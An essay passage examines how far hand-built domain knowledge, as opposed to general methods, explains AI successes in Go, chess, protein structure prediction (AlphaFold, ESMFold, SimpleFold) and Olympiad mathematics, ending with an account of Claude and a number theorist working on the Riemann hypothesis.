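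Marcus compared these programs with DQN, which was closer to a blank slate because it had learned Atari games without built-in rules, board representation, symmetries or tree search. He suspected, without direct evidence, that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go, failed, and not reported it. He inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to the extra structure, and called it an illustration of "the power of building in the right stuff".

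He was clearly right that "tabula rasa" was an exaggeration. But much of this structure serves many games. The same tree search works for Go, chess and shogi. The rules must be replaced for each game, but they are short and public, so adapting the system takes far less work than adapting Deep Blue's evaluation features would.

This reply supports the claim of generality only for a certain kind of game. Tree search was already available because researchers had spent decades developing it for games, and convolution suits anything laid out on a grid. Marcus conceded that AlphaZero's mechanisms might suffice for two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, but doubted they would suffice for much else. He also pointed out that a trained program might have to be retrained from scratch to play on a board of a different size.

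His paper contains two predictions that later work tested. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it really removed the remaining knowledge. He also expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either kind of system had alone.

### MuZero and the rules

When AlphaZero considers a move, it uses code written by its programmers to work out the resulting board position. Most practical problems have no such code. For example, nobody can write down exactly what will happen if a robot pushes a cup. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-written code with a model that the program learns.

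MuZero has three connected networks. The first, $h$, turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a *hidden state*, which is just a collection of numbers:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The second, $g$, takes a hidden state and an imagined move $a^k$, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state:

$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The third, $f$, uses a hidden state to suggest moves and estimate how well things will turn out:

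$$p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The search can then look several moves ahead by applying $g$ repeatedly, without using the rules. During training, MuZero takes part of a game it has played and makes predictions for five moves ahead. It then adjusts all three networks to bring the predictions closer to the moves the search preferred, the rewards that followed and the eventual result. The hidden state only has to contain the information needed for these predictions, so it does not have to look like a chessboard.

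DeepMind's statement that MuZero had no knowledge of the rules needs qualifying, because a simulator still applied the rules to every move MuZero actually played and provided the result of each game. MuZero learned to plan without the rules, but it couldn't have learned chess without a working chess program to practise on.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also compared the two programs in Go at different search times. Planning with the learned model worked as well as planning with the exact rules, even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds a move after training with searches of about 0.1 seconds. This is strong evidence that AlphaZero had not needed the rules for planning, because a learned model was a good enough substitute.

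MuZero also set a record across 57 Atari games. Its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A second version, which reused old experience by searching it again with newer networks, trained on 1% as many frames. It reached a median of 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier system with the same amount of data.

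So Marcus's first prediction failed, at least for the rules. His second was somewhat more accurate. MuZero needed machinery that AlphaZero lacked, including the learned model and a way to handle points scored during a game, but these additions were general, and the game-specific knowledge shrank. He had also said that tree search was of little value in Atari, and MuZero played those games well with almost no search. But in Ms. Pac-Man, searching more during training made it much better.

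The researchers still chose different settings for board games and Atari games, such as 800 simulations per move for board games and 50 for Atari. MuZero's learned model also allowed only one outcome for each move, so it did not account for dice, which TD-Gammon had handled in the early 1990s. Nor did it cover games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero played a much wider range of games than AlphaZero, but all of them had a fast simulator and a clear score.

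### KataGo puts Go knowledge back

Wu found with KataGo that adding human knowledge back still made a difference, even when self-play worked well. KataGo began with random play and used no human games, but Wu gave it some knowledge of Go.

Part of this knowledge was in the input, which included ladders, adjacent empty points and areas that were already safe. AlphaGo's forerunner also used the first two. Human beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. With a ladder feature, the program doesn't need many games to learn something a programmer can calculate.

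The rest came from what the network learned to predict. AlphaZero learned from only one fact about each finished game, which was who won. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, the result didn't show which corner. KataGo also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, so an error in one corner produced a correction for that corner.

Wu measured the value of each technique by removing it and training for about two days. The table shows roughly how many times as long training would take to reach the same strength without that technique.

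| Technique | Specific to Go? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Searching some moves thoroughly and others quickly | No | 1.37 |
| Exploring more moves, then leaving the bad ones out of the lesson | No | 1.25 |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts at the end of the game | Yes | 1.55 |

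The general techniques multiply to a factor of about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones to about 2.6, for a total of 9.1. KataGo's full advantage over ELF OpenGo was much larger, roughly a factor of 50, since it used about 1.4 GPU-years instead of 74. Wu suspects that his short experiments understate the techniques' value and that differences in software and infrastructure explain some of the remainder. Go knowledge clearly contributed substantially to the saving, but it doesn't account for all of it.

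The line between general and specific techniques is also blurry here. Ownership of points is a concept from Go, but Wu thinks that training a system to predict the smaller results that make up a final result would help in other domains too. If we count that as a general technique, only the factor of 1.55 is attributable to Go-specific techniques. Conversely, a general technique may not work equally well everywhere. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model, but warns that the best split of computing between playing more games and searching more deeply may differ between Go and chess.

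Domain knowledge seems to have made KataGo learn more efficiently rather than raised the strength it could eventually reach. AlphaGo Zero had already become far stronger than any human without such knowledge. But Wu measured how quickly programs improved, and two-day experiments are too short to show whether the versions without Go knowledge would eventually have caught up. The distinction hardly matters to anyone with a fixed budget, because greater efficiency means a stronger program.

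KataGo's developers used its efficiency to train stronger versions. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), later versions trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as the first, and KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The same paper describes programs trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, which beat it even though it had both self-play training and added knowledge of Go.

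KataGo had more built-in knowledge than AlphaGo Zero, but it was also more flexible within Go, in one respect that Marcus had raised. Wu varied the board size and rule details during training, and a single network learned to play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19. Adapting KataGo to chess would still take more work than adapting AlphaGo Zero.

### Simple methods and accumulated knowledge

AlphaGo Zero also became evidence in an older dispute about how AI will develop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for about a decade over "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it outgrows the rest of the world. They disagreed, among other things, about whether ability comes mainly from a good basic design or from a large stock of specialised knowledge and components.

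Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that the program supported his side of the debate with Hanson. By his account, Hanson had expected accumulated domain knowledge to matter more than design, and systems to rely on components from many companies. Yet a single laboratory had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the program and made it stronger. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

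The ratings support him on design, because improvements not specific to Go added far more playing strength than the human knowledge DeepMind discarded. There is less support for his dismissal of that knowledge, since Master had made most of the progress while still using it, and KataGo later benefited from some of it. Other developers also copied the method quickly, and both ELF OpenGo and KataGo had done so by early 2019.

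AlphaZero was better evidence for Yudkowsky than AlphaGo Zero had been. A commenter on his essay had given sensible reasons to expect trouble in chess. Counting the pieces is a quick and fairly good way to judge who is ahead, so a slow neural network might lose to a program that searches much faster. Within two months AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. The commenter then estimated that Stockfish might have done as well with the same processing power. That doubt was reasonable until Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network in 2020.

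Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that far outperform any human at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting statistical models, and that nobody takes these as a sign that general AI is near. He praised AlphaGo Zero as a new such tool but thought that one more tool gave little indication of how many were still missing. In his view, systems that do many different things usually need complicated combinations of tools, and success in one small class of games couldn't show otherwise.

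He repeated much of this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He accepted that AlphaGo was an unusually large step but said that computing had produced comparable ones for 70 years. He added that experienced researchers could list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go easier. Two months later, MuZero removed one of the most important of these, that the program has exact rules to plan with. It kept others, including a clear winner and unlimited practice.

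Hanson's caution about AlphaGo Zero holds up well, since neither the program nor its successors became a general AI. His broader view has fared worse. He had said that the best evidence would be the complexity of the strongest broad systems, and had agreed that a long trend of growing ability without growing complexity would count against him. In 2020, a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, used a simple standard design and a great deal of computing, and could do many tasks without separate training for each.

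GPT-3 did not beat the best specialised system on many of those tasks, as the same commenter noted. But its successors can write, program and answer questions in many fields, and their designs are still fairly uniform. This is much harder to reconcile with Hanson's picture of many separate tools, or with his estimate in the interview that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Some of the complexity may have moved into the training data and the harness, in which case part of his argument would still hold.

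Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a narrower prediction about a year after the original exchange. He expected that if someone made a breakthrough with domain-specific tricks and major laboratories kept working on the problem, a more general method would overtake it fairly soon. His example was Google Translate, which had switched from systems that analysed the grammar of each sentence to neural networks trained on the whole task.

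Shah didn't think this favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson. He argued that general building blocks are compatible with a world of many specialised systems, because people can use the same kind of network to build a translator and a separate system for surgery. AlphaZero is a good illustration, since it used one general method but a separate network for each game.

The steps from AlphaGo to AlphaZero fit Shah's prediction, but they happened before it was made. MuZero came later, so it did test the prediction, and it supported it by matching AlphaZero with less built-in knowledge and a wider range. But the strongest public Go program in 2022 still had hand-engineered features, and the champion chess program, Stockfish, has kept its hand-designed search rules. Perhaps the major laboratories had lost interest in these games, in which case Shah's condition doesn't apply. We should also expect specialised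 knowledge to persist when many people care about a single task, since they can take the latest general method and add whatever knowledge still helps.

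## AlphaFold: when the result is valued for itself

People valued AlphaGo mostly for what it suggested about AI, since hardly anyone needs a computer to play Go for them. Biologists do need to know the shapes of proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts them very accurately. Its design contains a lot of expert knowledge. Whether that knowledge should lower its credit depends on whether the person judging it wants protein shapes or evidence about progress in AI.

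### The problem and the 2020 result

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a three-dimensional structure. The structure largely determines what the protein can do, such as which other molecules it binds. Reading the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy, but finding a structure by experiment takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that structures were known for around 100,000 different proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

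Every two years, a competition called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests how well computers can fill this gap. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, so no team can look up the answers. The main score, the global distance test (GDT), lines up the prediction with the experimental structure and averages four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

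Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within $d$ ångströms of their true positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. As a rule of thumb, a score of 70 means the overall fold is right, 90 means the atomic details are right too, and anything above 95 is within the accuracy of experiments (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*).

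The first AlphaFold ranked first in 2018 with a median score of 68.5. AlphaFold 2, a completely new design, reached 92.4 in 2020, and 87 on proteins with no detectable resemblance to a known structure. Its median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had built a competing system, reported in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) that AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. He hadn't expected scores above 90 until the late 2020s.

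AlphaFold was also accurate on proteins outside the competition. Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in the training data.

### What DeepMind built in

AlphaFold 2 is a learned system, but its designers fitted it closely to proteins. A prediction takes five steps:

1. The program searches databases of sequences for related proteins and lines them up in a *multiple sequence alignment*. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other.
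2. It looks for *templates*, which are known structures of related proteins.
3. A network called the Evoformer processes the alignment together with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids. The entry describes how the two are placed relative to each other. In a *triangle update*, the network revises the entry for one pair by using the entries that link both members to a third amino acid.
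4. The *structure module* treats each amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn freely, and assembles the pieces. Its main operation, *invariant point attention*, does not depend on which way the whole protein is facing.
5. The program feeds its output back through the network up to three more times, which is called *recycling*.

Triangle updates reflect a fact of geometry. For any three points,

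$$d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$$

so if two amino acids are each 5 ångströms from a third, they can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (AlQuraishi, 2021), AlQuraishi explains that many researchers, including his own group, had tried to enforce this rule mathematically. AlphaFold 2 only makes it easy for the three entries to influence one another, and training does the rest. Similarly, nobody wrote a rule to reward hydrogen bonds, the weak links that help hold a protein in shape, but the network forms them anyway.

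AlphaFold's domain knowledge is therefore of a different kind from Deep Blue's. Deep Blue's builders wrote down which positions were good, while AlphaFold's builders mostly used theirs to make the right structures easier to learn. Some of it would also be easier to reuse. Triangle updates could help with other problems about points in space, but sequence alignments are only possible for molecules with evolutionary relatives.

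### What the ablations show

Jumper and colleagues tested many versions of AlphaFold 2 with parts removed. Removing some of the most elaborate parts individually made surprisingly little difference. Accuracy hardly changed without invariant point attention, which AlQuraishi found shocking. By his reading, removing only recycling also did little harm, although Jumper and colleagues say that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy". Removing both reduced accuracy considerably, so each can apparently make up for much of the loss of the other.

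The sequence databases overlapped in the same way. Removing one large database lowered the mean score by 0.4 points, removing another lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Someone who saw only the first two results would conclude that neither database was important. The contributions clearly don't add up for these two pairs, although *Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold, describes the contributions of the system's parts as largely adding up to the whole.

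The other results are less dramatic:

- There are two kinds of triangle update. Either kind alone gives high accuracy, and the two together do better.
- Templates can't explain the score of 87 on proteins that resembled no known structure. Some of the five networks that DeepMind trained for the final system did not use templates at all.
- Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but going beyond 100 adds little.
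- Training on AlphaFold's own confident predictions, in addition to experimental structures, improved accuracy considerably.
- A final clean-up with a hand-written model of physical forces removed impossible bond angles and similar faults, but did not improve accuracy.

The alignments seem the hardest of the specialised inputs to do without. They are also the oldest idea among them, since academic groups had been predicting contacts from alignments for years. DeepMind's contribution was to give the network the raw alignment instead of a statistical summary.

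### Why an industrial group got there first

Team size is a poor explanation for DeepMind's lead. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), written after the first AlphaFold's success, estimates that DeepMind had about ten people working on the problem, while dozens of academic groups had perhaps a few hundred researchers in total.

AlQuraishi blamed the way academics worked. Groups kept their methods secret until each competition was over, so they learned from one another only once every two years. One group had worked out how to predict distances between amino acids, and another had excellent software for turning cruder predictions into a structure. He thought the two groups together might have rivalled the first AlphaFold. University laboratories also had almost no professional software engineers. He guessed that half of DeepMind's improvement came from simple ideas and half from engineering.

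After the much bigger win in 2020, he mainly credited the particular people on the team, and then how DeepMind organised them. They were experienced, had few administrative duties, and shared the credit, with 18 joint first authors on the competition abstract. He called this style of research "fast and focused", but he thought a slower effort spread over many laboratories would have published more ideas useful for other problems.

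Computing power mattered less than AlQuraishi had expected. The main training run used 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, which is a lot for a university but modest compared with AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs. When he read the full description of the method, he was most impressed that careful engineering had made brute force unnecessary. He estimated that academics would have needed at least five or six more years to achieve the same result. This is only an informed guess; he had earlier said ten years, and a friend had said two.

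Repeating the work was much easier than doing it first. *OpenProteinSet* describes the training of OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2. On 90 protein domains from the 2022 competition, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

The largest human input came from outside DeepMind. If each of the 100,000 known structures had taken one person just six months, they would have required 50,000 person-years of laboratory work. DeepMind's paper has 34 authors, who would have put in fewer than 140 person-years even if they had all worked on AlphaFold full time for four years. Every competitor could use the same structures, so they don't explain DeepMind's lead. But they are a good reason to doubt that the method would work as well on a problem without such a collection. Bouatta and colleagues raise this doubt about RNA, another molecule that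 folds into complicated shapes.

### Who has reason to discount the result

Suppose a crystallographer uses a predicted structure to help interpret X-ray measurements of a protein. An accurate prediction is equally useful whether the network learned some piece of geometry or an engineer built it in. Bouatta and colleagues compare structure prediction to a powerful new experimental technique, and the comparison works well here, since nobody thinks less of an X-ray structure because physicists spent decades improving the equipment.

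For a user, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count only the resources she uses herself. With AlphaFold, a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics chip for each network, plus the database search. DeepMind has already paid for the experts and released the code. The user should still care whether the prediction is right, and AlphaFold helps by estimating its accuracy for each amino acid.

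Knowing what the builders put in also helps her guess where the system will fail. An alignment describes a family of proteins, so AlphaFold 2 may miss the effect of a single mutation, and it may struggle with a protein that has few relatives or was designed from scratch. It also learned mostly from proteins in crystals, whose shapes may differ from those in a living cell. These are reasons to check a prediction, but they don't make a correct one less valuable.

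Someone who sees AlphaFold as a step towards general AI has much more reason to discount it. AlphaFold 2 can only predict protein structures, and reusing its method elsewhere would take a lot of work. DeepMind had to replace its own 2018 system with "a completely different model" to do the same task better. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* (2026), a review of the first three versions, describes a distinct architecture for each.

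DeepMind went from Go to biology in a few years, bringing mainly skilled people and a way of working. Bouatta and colleagues point out that Go and protein structure prediction have a lot in common, including an enormous number of possibilities, a clear measure of success and plenty of data. Yet AlphaFold 2 did not use reinforcement learning, the core of AlphaGo's method. Its most important general component, *attention*, which lets a network learn which parts of its input should influence one another, came from machine translation.

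AlQuraishi expected DeepMind to run short of similar problems fairly soon, because few scientific questions have both a clear objective and a large, representative dataset. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a strong team can solve a well-defined problem with deep learning when the data exist, but weak evidence that one system can solve many such problems.

The Nobel Prize in Chemistry fits the user's point of view. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* notes that Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received it in 2024 for protein structure prediction. They shared it with David Baker, who received half for designing new proteins by computer. That year's physics prize went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that made modern neural networks possible. The chemistry prize therefore rewarded a result in chemistry and was not a judgment of how general AlphaFold's methods are. It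 also did not reward an explanation of how proteins fold, since AlphaFold predicts the final structure without showing how the chain gets there.

### How much of the engineering was needed

Later systems have dropped some of AlphaFold 2's specialised parts. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024. According to *Architectural highlights of AlphaFold3*, it still uses alignments and templates but handles the alignments more simply. Its new structure module is a *diffusion* network that starts from random atom positions and gradually corrects them.

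This change probably helped widen AlphaFold's range. AlphaFold 2's rigid pieces follow the backbone of an amino acid, which a drug molecule lacks. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, a review, notes that AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, alone or combined with proteins.

ESMFold, from Meta, dropped the alignments instead. It uses a language model trained to fill in hidden amino acids in a huge number of protein sequences. To do this well, the model has to learn much of the same evolutionary information that AlphaFold 2 gets from an alignment. ESMFold keeps AlphaFold 2's table of pairs and triangle updates.

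Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went furthest. Their system, built at Apple, has no alignments, table of pairs, triangle updates or built-in rotational symmetry. It is made of standard *transformer* blocks, the design behind most language models, and learns much as an image generator does. During training, the program mixes a real structure $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = t\,x + (1 - t)\,\varepsilon$$

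The network learns to predict the direction $x - \varepsilon$, which leads from the noise to the structure. To predict a structure, the program starts from pure noise at $t = 0$ and follows the network's directions until $t = 1$. The researchers rotated the training examples at random to teach the network that orientation doesn't matter.

SimpleFold still uses some domain knowledge. It groups atoms by amino acid, starts with rule-based shapes for the individual amino acids, and has an extra training target for the distances between nearby atoms. In addition to its own network, it uses a 3-billion-parameter language model from the same family as ESMFold's.

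Wang and colleagues compared the systems on 183 proteins from CAMEO22, another standard test, and on 70 harder ones from the 2020 CASP competition. The table gives the mean TM-score, which measures overall similarity to the true structure on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Alignments | Triangle updates | CAMEO22 | CASP 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
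| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

The largest SimpleFold reaches 97% of AlphaFold 2's score on the easier proteins but only 85% on the harder ones. ESMFold kept the triangle updates and did no better than SimpleFold on the harder proteins, which suggests that most of the gap with AlphaFold 2 comes from losing the alignments. The comparison isn't clean, since the systems also differ in size and training data, but it is consistent with AlphaFold's own ablations.

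SimpleFold's simpler design is already better for some purposes. Many proteins switch between several shapes, and SimpleFold can generate a range of them. In one test, its estimates of how much each protein varies had a correlation of 0.44 with detailed simulations of moving proteins, compared with 0.10 for AlphaFold 2. A user would choose a predictor by how well it suits the task. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* recommends AlphaFold 2 for individual structures, and predictors based on language models when there is no alignment or the number of proteins is very large.

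### Learning from AlphaFold's predictions

Wang and colleagues say that SimpleFold's results challenge the field's reliance on complex, specialised designs, but SimpleFold learned mostly from the output of such designs. About 98% of the structures used to train its largest version were predictions: 270,000 from AlphaFold and 8.6 million from a collection that combines AlphaFold's predictions with ESMFold's. The other 160,000 or so were experimental. Even in the final stage of training, which used only the best data, more than 60% of the structures came from AlphaFold.

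The ESMFold predictions aren't an independent source either, because Meta trained ESMFold partly on about 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2. Some of AlphaFold's engineering therefore also reached SimpleFold indirectly. Even OpenFold's developers used AlphaFold 2 to generate training structures, because training the whole system from scratch would have cost too much.

Learning from predictions is legitimate. AlphaFold 2 also did it, drawing three quarters of the examples in its final training from its own earlier predictions. But the network that made those predictions had learned from experimental structures, and Jumper and colleagues report that their design reaches high accuracy when trained on experimental structures alone. They credit the geometry built into the network with making it learn much more efficiently from limited data.

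SimpleFold therefore shows that a general-purpose network can represent much of what AlphaFold learned about protein structure, but not that such a network could have discovered it from the experiments available in 2020. The rules that Casper and colleagues propose for distillation would count the computing used to build the earlier model. By the same reasoning, we should count AlphaFold's engineering when we ask what SimpleFold's accuracy required.

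A simple protein model can't generate reliable training data for itself as easily as a Go program can, because there is no cheap way to check millions of predicted protein structures. In Go, the rules determine the result of every practice game.

In their paper's most relevant experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter SimpleFold on four datasets of increasing size, the first containing only experimental structures. Accuracy tended to improve as they added structures predicted by other models. A stronger test would be whether a general-purpose network trained only on experimental structures and the sequences of other proteins could match AlphaFold 2 on the hard targets. If it could, AlphaFold's specialised design would look like a way to get the result sooner rather than a requirement for getting it.

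## Mathematics: from specialised provers to general models

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, allows something close to a controlled comparison of specialised and general systems, because Google DeepMind tried two specialised programs on its problems in 2024 and a general-purpose language model in 2025. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, split evenly between two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants must write full proofs, so guessing the right answer earns very little.

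### Silver with specialised programs

In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems.

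AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a system that treats proving a theorem much as AlphaZero treats a board game:

1. Before the contest, a language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is still a statement to practise on.
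2. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement with a network-guided tree search, and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.
3. For the contest, people translated the problems into Lean.
4. On the hardest problems, the system generated a huge number of variants of the problem and trained on those before solving the original.

The first problem of 2024 shows what the translators had to do. It asks for all real numbers $\alpha$ such that, for every positive whole number $n$,

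$$\lfloor \alpha \rfloor + \lfloor 2\alpha \rfloor + \dots + \lfloor n\alpha \rfloor \ \text{ is a multiple of } n,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $\alpha = 2$ the sum is $n(n+1)$, which works. With $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 2$ it is 3, which doesn't. The answer is the even integers. A translator has to write the condition in Lean's notation, which takes a few lines, and AlphaProof still had to find the answer as well as prove it.

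So the translation took little labour. AlphaProof's solving time departed further from the contest's rules. It solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, which is sixteen times the length of a contest session.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds after someone had translated the problem into the program's geometric language. It combines a hand-written engine, which derives everything it can from the known facts about a figure, with a language model that proposes an extra point or line when the engine gets stuck. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports what each part of the first AlphaGeometry contributed on 30 old Olympiad problems. The engine alone solved 14, the engine with hand-written rules for adding points solved 18, and the full system solved 25.

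Further hand-engineering reduced the language model's apparent advantage. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, added an algebraic technique from the 1970s to the same kind of engine. The resulting system solved 21 problems without a neural network, running on a laptop with five minutes per problem. The learned part of AlphaGeometry therefore added 11 problems compared with one hand-engineered system, but only four compared with a better one.

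### Gold with general models

In July 2025, both DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-level scores from language models that read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English.

| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) | OpenAI's experimental model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 42 | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Gold threshold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
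| Input | Translated by people | Official text | Official text |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Contest time | Contest time |
| Marking | Two prominent mathematicians | The contest's own markers | Three former medallists |

The rise from 28 to 35 points exaggerates the improvement in problem-solving, because the gold cutoff for human contestants also rose by six points in 2025. The systems went from just below the cutoff to exactly on it. The conditions changed more. The 2025 models worked without the translators or the extra days, and one model handled algebra, geometry and combinatorics.

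A general-purpose model may still have been prepared for the contest. DeepMind said it had trained Gemini on theorem-proving data, given it a curated collection of good solutions, and put general tips on Olympiad problems in its instructions. Many general models now rely on expert-made data of this kind. OpenAI said its gains came from general advances in reinforcement learning and from letting the model think for longer. A later result gives this some support. A few weeks afterwards, OpenAI entered a group of general models, including the Olympiad one, in the 2025 programming olympiad and scored at gold level without training any of them for it. A year earlier, it had used the specialised o1-ioi.

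Specialised provers were also still improving. Harmonic's Aristotle, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. The general models had therefore caught up with the specialised approach but had not beaten it. They were much easier to move to a new task, though, because a model that reads English can start without anyone first rebuilding a field's definitions in Lean.

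### Tao's warning about formats

On the day OpenAI announced its result, the mathematician Terence Tao warned on social media against treating an AI system's ability as a single quantity. What a system can do may vary enormously with the resources and help it gets and with how people report its results. He illustrated this with a human Olympiad team whose leader changes the rules:

- The students get several days per problem.
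- The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form.
- The students may use calculators, textbooks, proof software or the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together.
- The leader steers them away from approaches that are going nowhere.
- The leader submits only the best of their six solutions.
- If no solution is good enough, the team quietly withdraws, and nobody hears that it took part.

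In every version, the students still write the solutions, but Tao pointed out that a team that might not win bronze under the normal rules could win gold in some of these versions. He therefore advised against comparing AI systems with each other or with human contestants unless someone other than the competing companies had set the test conditions.

Selecting the best attempt can make a surprisingly large difference. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and somebody can recognise a correct solution, the chance of success in $k$ attempts is

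$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a probability $p = 0.1$ of solving a problem on each attempt, 32 independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one correct solution. In practice, recognising the correct solution is the difficult part. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored about 13 points on the 2025 problems even with answers selected from 32 attempts. They built a harness that made the model criticise and correct its own proofs until they passed repeated checks, and the model then solved five of the six problems. Models from two other companies also solved five with the same harness.

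Tao's first two changes clearly apply to the 2024 result and not to those of 2025. It is less clear whether teamwork and selection apply to the later models, because Gemini Deep Think explores many lines of thought in parallel and neither company published how much computing it used. I don't think this takes much away from the advance in methods, since a system that can tell which of its own attempts is right has a useful ability that a person would otherwise have to supply. It does mean that "as good as a gold medallist" describes a model together with its computing budget.

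### How people and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

In research there are no contest rules, so each of Tao's changes is legitimate. They matter only when we ask who did what. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots$$

extended to nearly all complex numbers. It states that every zero of this function with real part between 0 and 1 has real part exactly ½, which tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

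Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked on the hypothesis at least twice in 2026, with very different amounts of human help. In August, Jarred Sumner asked Claude to resolve it. According to Anthropic, Claude couldn't, but it found a new result about the zeros in the process. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement to keep going. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces the work of one *sub-agent*, a copy of Claude that another copy had briefed. The sub-agent worked for three hours and 34 minutes without using the internet, found that the idea in its brief didn't work, and then used the same mathematical object in a way the brief hadn't suggested.

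The November proof had a much more active human partner. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had been drawn to the problem since his student days (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The best evidence of his contribution is his own note, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding real setting. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

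In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove an analogous statement in a different number system, using functions with a zero of high *multiplicity*, where many of their derivatives also vanish. Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so the argument doesn't transfer directly. Alpöge and Claude replaced multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ links to study the primes up to $X$, or 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected the line giving this length to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

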